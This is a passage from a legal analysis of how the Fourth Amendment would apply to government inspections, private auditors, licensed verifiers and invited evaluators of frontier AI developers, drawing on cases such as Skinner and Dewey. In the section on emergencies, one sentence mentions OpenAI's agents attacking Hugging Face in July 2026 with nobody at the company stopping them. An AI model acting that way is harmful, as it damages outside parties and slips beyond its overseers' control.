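The government would have a stronger case for inspecting without a warrant if it needed inspectors at the five training sites every working day. That would mean about 1,250 visits a year, and getting a separate warrant for each would be a real burden. But daily visits would be much more intrusive, and a judge might prefer a warrant that lasted several weeks.

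An inspectorate that wanted the exception should begin by using warrants, since it would not need the exception if they caused no problems. If companies regularly delayed visits or deleted evidence while judges considered applications, the inspectorate would have the kind of proof that Kansas lacked.

The statute must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, and Congress could meet this condition by drafting it carefully. The Los Angeles rule failed because any officer could choose any hotel at any time. The hypothetical statute fixes a minimum number of visits for every site and lists what inspectors may examine. A developer worried about trade secrets could raise the issue at the injunction hearing, as a mine owner can.

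Random draws help an inspectorate get warrants because they keep officials from choosing which sites to inspect, but they could be a weakness in a warrantless program. In *Dewey*, the Supreme Court warned that warrantless inspections may be objectionable if they are so "random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that an owner has no real expectation of them. Under the earlier plan, a data center running only released models had a one-in-three chance of avoiding inspection for five years, so a court might object that many owners would hardly expect a visit. A warrantless program should therefore inspect every site and use chance only to choose the date.

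Congress would be wise to let inspectors seek warrants too. Without that power, they might have no way to inspect a company that refused if a court rejected the exception. But including it could weaken the case for warrantless inspections, since Vratil used Kansas's unused warrant power as evidence that the state did not need them.

### Emergencies and consent

Under *Camara*, officials can still enter without a warrant in an emergency. At an AI facility, an emergency would be a serious danger that is happening or about to happen and leaves no time to get a warrant. If someone were copying a model's weights out of a data center, officials could probably enter to disconnect the servers. They would also have had a good argument for entering OpenAI's premises on July 12, 2026, if they had known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and that nobody at the company would stop the agents.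 A warning that a model due next month could be dangerous would not justify entry without a warrant.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would not by itself prove an emergency that justifies inspection without a warrant. The text received by the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, which includes "impending" risk. Officials would normally have time to get a warrant before the order lapsed.

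The power to enter without a warrant ends when the danger ends. Once officials have stopped the model or cut the connection, they can stay long enough to make sure the danger does not return. As in *Tyler*, they would need a warrant to come back and investigate the cause. While inside, they can do what the danger requires, but they cannot read unrelated safety tests just because the files are open.

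A developer that consents to a visit can let inspectors into one room and keep them out of another, and it can usually end the visit partway through. The person who agrees must have authority over the area, or reasonably appear to, so inspectors should ask a senior manager rather than a receptionist or a security guard. Consent must be voluntary. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a woman had not consented when she let police in after they told her they had a warrant. A legislature cannot create valid consent just by making it a condition of a license. Vratil struck down that part of the Kansas law because it made kennel owners give up a constitutional right in order to stay in business. A similar clause in an AI license would probably be upheld only if the Constitution already allowed the inspections without a warrant.

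### Private auditors

Congress could avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to admit private auditors. The FRONTIER Act would entitle yearly auditors and licensed verifiers to timely access to the "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information they reasonably need.

A developer would have less power to restrict its verifier than its auditor, because its limits on a verifier would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report would also have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access, so a developer that hid something would at least draw attention to it.

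Neither could fully replace an inspector. The access duties apply to the developer, so a separate cloud provider would not have to open its server halls. A verifier could be turned away at the data center, as the inspectors were, and could not ask a judge for a warrant. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to use only data centers that agree to admit their auditors. Smaller frontier developers would have no auditor under the bill.

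Illinois's SB 315 also relies on yearly private audits, so it raises the same question as the federal bill about when a private auditor is searching on the government's behalf.

The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned drug and alcohol tests for railroad workers. Federal rules required railroads to test workers after major accidents, but only allowed them to do so in some other situations, such as after certain safety violations. The railroads were private companies, and the government argued that the optional tests were private searches.

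The Supreme Court disagreed. The government had overridden state laws and union contracts that hindered the optional tests, and had forbidden railroads to bargain away their power to conduct them. It had also reserved a right to receive some of the results, and required workers who refused a test to leave their duties. The Court held that these signs of government encouragement and participation were enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply, even though the tests were optional for railroads.

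The FRONTIER Act's verifiers look more like government agents than the railroads did. The Commerce Department would license them and approve their methods. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for denying it access. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could also order an extra assessment after an incident, which would be hard to distinguish from sending its own inspectors.

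Whether the yearly audit would count as a government search is less clear. The developer would choose the auditor, who would mainly check whether it had followed its own framework. Federal law has long required public companies to hire independent accountants, and nobody normally regards their work as a government search. The bill is unclear about how much of the audit report officials would see. One clause gives the Commerce Department and the Attorney General a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication. The second clause would make it easier to argue that the auditor was collecting information for the government.

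For SB 315, too, a court would look at whether the state chose the auditors, directed their work or received their raw findings. The more of these things Illinois did, the more an audit would resemble a search by the state. A requirement only to hire an auditor and publish a summary would be much closer to the accounting rules.

Even if a court decided that an audit was a government search, the audit could still be lawful. *Skinner* upheld the railroad tests without requiring warrants, partly because the rules left little discretion to the people who ordered the tests and partly because alcohol leaves the blood while officials wait for a judge. The concern about losing evidence has some force for logs that a developer can delete. The argument about limited discretion has much less force for audits, because a verifier would decide for itself which records it needed and how often to report,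 subject to the six-month minimum and any regulations.

The bill has a more specific problem under *Patel* because its section on verifiers gives a developer no procedure for challenging a request for access before penalties begin to accumulate. If a developer refused a request that it thought too broad and lost in court 30 days later, it could owe up to $30 million. Congress could fix this by letting the developer take the dispute to a judge within a few days, and by starting the penalties only if it still refused after losing. The developer would have to preserve the disputed records in the meantime.

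### Evaluators who come by invitation

In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for evaluators with "employee-like access." Such evaluators raise fewer constitutional questions if companies invite them voluntarily, because the companies have then consented. An evaluator who works at a company every day might also learn more than an inspector who comes for two weeks.

| | Yearly auditor | Licensed verifier | Invited evaluator |
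|---|---|---|---|
| Why the developer admits them | Legal duty | Legal duty | Its own choice |
| Who selects them | Developer | Developer, from those the government licenses | Developer |
| What officials receive | A redacted report, perhaps an unredacted one | The full report, and supporting materials on request | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Government search? | Arguable | Probably | Not unless officials become involved |

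The arrangement's weakness is that the developer can end it. A company that learned its evaluator was about to report a serious failure could cancel the contract, unless the contract prevented that. It could also let the evaluator visit its office without disclosing a second data center. An inspectorate could use what the evaluator chose to report, and a detailed account of a broken rule might support a specific-evidence warrant. But if the inspectorate sent the evaluator back to look for more, the company could argue that the evaluator had become the inspectorate's agent.

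The same risk arises if officials pressure companies to accept evaluators. Suppose the Commerce Department told developers to expect an emergency order if they had no evaluator, and then asked the evaluators for weekly reports. No law would require the arrangement, but under *Skinner* the government can be responsible for a private search it did not order. A developer that agreed only because of the threat could also argue that its consent was not voluntary.
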